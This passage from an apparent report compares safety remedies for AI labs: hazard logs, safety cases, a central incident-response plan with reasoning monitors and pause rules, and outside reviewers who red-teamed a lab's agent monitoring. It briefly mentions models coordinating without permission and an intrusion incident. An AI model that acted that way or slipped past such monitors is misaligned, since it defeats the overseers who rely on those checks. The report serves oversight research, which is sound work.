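Two successes in 40 attempts are plausibly consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 17%, so the entry gives the count without estimating the likelihood. The closing condition would have prevented the mistake with the firewall ticket. The list of people who rely on the entry is less common, but one could have helped Boeing's engineers when they changed MCAS.

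A log addresses fragmentation and inconsistency if every team uses the same one and somebody keeps it up to date. Staff could restrict access to the transcripts and leave the rest of each entry open to colleagues. A log does not make anyone act on its entries, and no trial has compared organisations with and without one.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A hazard log is a list of problems, while a safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare how such industries use safety cases with recent proposals to use them for advanced AI.

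Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are fairly well placed to keep hazard logs because they already do some of the necessary work. Developers run evaluations, publish research on safety problems, and describe risks and safeguards in system cards. Their capability thresholds also resemble the graded safety levels that engineers use for cars. This assessment seems generous, because a system card describes a model at one moment and usually includes no owner or deadline for the remaining fixes. However, Feakins and colleagues worked from published material, so they could not judge any logs that labs keep privately.

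One review of AI safety case proposals argues that they mainly lack an argument covering the system's whole life. The proposals focus on whether a finished model is safe to release, and they usually answer that tests found nothing bad enough to prevent it. Aircraft engineers use tests as only one part of an argument that also covers the decisions they made throughout design to keep an engine from hurting people. A lab doing the same would record why it chose certain training data or rewards and what hazards it expected from them.

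AI developers also have no settled list of hazards. Some authors count only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage exceeds that threshold. Engineers in established industries derive specific safety requirements from standards, but AI developers have few such standards.

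The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to labs writing safety cases, arguing that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that writing a good safety case involves gathering that evidence, starting early in development. They concede that a bad one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what everyone already believes.

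An RAF Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had left many hazards open or unclassified in their log, and the contractor did not tell its customer how many. A safety case can help with fragmentation by making its author collect evidence from every team, and with misunderstanding by explaining why the evidence supports the conclusion. It can only do so if the author is free to conclude that the system is not safe. No trial has tested safety cases in AI.

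### One centre for incidents

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) sets out a plan to centralise the company's response to misbehaving models. OpenAI will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, such as agents coordinating without permission, and the response for each level of severity. It will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify an outside organisation or approve a restart.

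The most promising rule covers alerts from the automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June could not have dismissed the alert as false and let the test run, because they had correctly identified a message board. Unlike NASA during Columbia's last flight, OpenAI would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

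The rule would not necessarily have applied to the June alert. That alert came from a network scan, and OpenAI was still writing its severity levels when it published the plan. The rule also depends on someone answering the page, though OpenAI is building tools to end a test automatically if no one does.

A centre mainly addresses delay. It would also help with fragmentation, since the same people would see the alert in June and the server crash in July, and with misunderstanding if those people include specialists in how models behave. But no trial has tested this remedy either, and OpenAI's August post describes its changes without giving results. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found weaknesses in the monitoring that should supply such a centre with information, but they examined it as it was on 21 July, before the plan existed.

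OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach when it published its plan to clarify who decides on notifying outsiders, but it took another 15 days to tell Australia. This is discouraging, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI had not finished putting the plan into practice.

Centralisation also creates a single point of failure. Suppose a centre loses 5% of warnings. If the tester can also phone the person running the test, and that call independently fails 30% of the time, only 1.5% of warnings fail by both routes. A company that tells staff to leave everything to the centre gives up this protection. Staff may also stop following up their own warnings because they assume the centre is doing it.

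OpenAI avoids this weakness in its computer networks by now putting high-risk code behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that the failure of one layer does not let the code out. The plan does not describe a similar backup for when the centre wrongly dismisses a warning. An employee could use OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, but a dangerous test might be over before the review was finished.

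A lab that copied the plan would benefit from letting the people closest to a test stop it without central approval. It could also rehearse by having a manager send a realistic false warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long it takes for someone to pause the test.

### Outsiders with deep access

An outside reviewer can carry a warning past managers who have overlooked or dismissed it. Rein and Kaufman describe an exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring. The two reviewers could read the company's code, internal documents and its monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers from several teams. They then gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a private 61-page report.

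Few employees have reason to spend three weeks comparing what different teams believe about the same safeguard. Reviewers who do so can piece together fragmented information and find documents that don't match the code. They may also recognise a danger that staff have come to see as normal. They are less useful against delay, because a hazard may have existed for months before they arrive.

The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows that reviewers can get more evidence by raising questions about the data. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Each of their first two reports raised such questions, and each time the company invited them back. On the last visit, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI used some of their work in its own report. Like NASA's aviation reporting system, the reviewers had no management role in the organisation whose hazards they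 were studying.

Unlike NASA, the reviewers needed OpenAI's permission, and the company limited what they could examine and publish. METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. The reviewers also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about the pressure makes them easier to trust. But an investigator who hopes to be invited back is in a weaker position than America's National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's consent to investigate a crash.

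METR wants future investigators to have more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. That would help them explain why a model misbehaved, but to find out why people missed a warning, they would also need the company's alerts, messages and meeting notes.

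The two exercises at OpenAI show that outsiders can find things worth reporting, but not that companies with outside reviewers have fewer accidents. A lab that wanted an independent channel could agree in advance to let reviewers report urgent hazards directly to its board or a regulator, even if managers object. It could still protect trade secrets by limiting what reviewers publish.

### The six remedies compared

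The table gives the main failure that each remedy addresses, although several help with more than one.

| Remedy | Main failure addressed | Best evidence | What a lab would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handover | Misunderstanding | Hospitals only: 23% fewer errors, with no comparison group (Starmer and colleagues) | Fix the moments for a handover and have the recipient repeat the finding |
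| Checklist | Inconsistent records | Hospitals only: a large benefit in 2009 (Haynes and colleagues), no clear benefit in Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | Ask for an observation under each item and watch how teams use the list |
| Hazard log | Fragmentation | No trial | Keep one log across teams, with an owner and a closing condition for each hazard |
| Safety case | Fragmentation | No trial | Start the argument during design and agree which hazards it must cover |
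| Central incident response | Delay | No trial | Pause tests when staff cannot rule out a serious alert, and keep a second route open |
| Outside reviewers | Fragmentation | No trial; two exercises at OpenAI | Open internal records and let reviewers report urgent hazards without permission |
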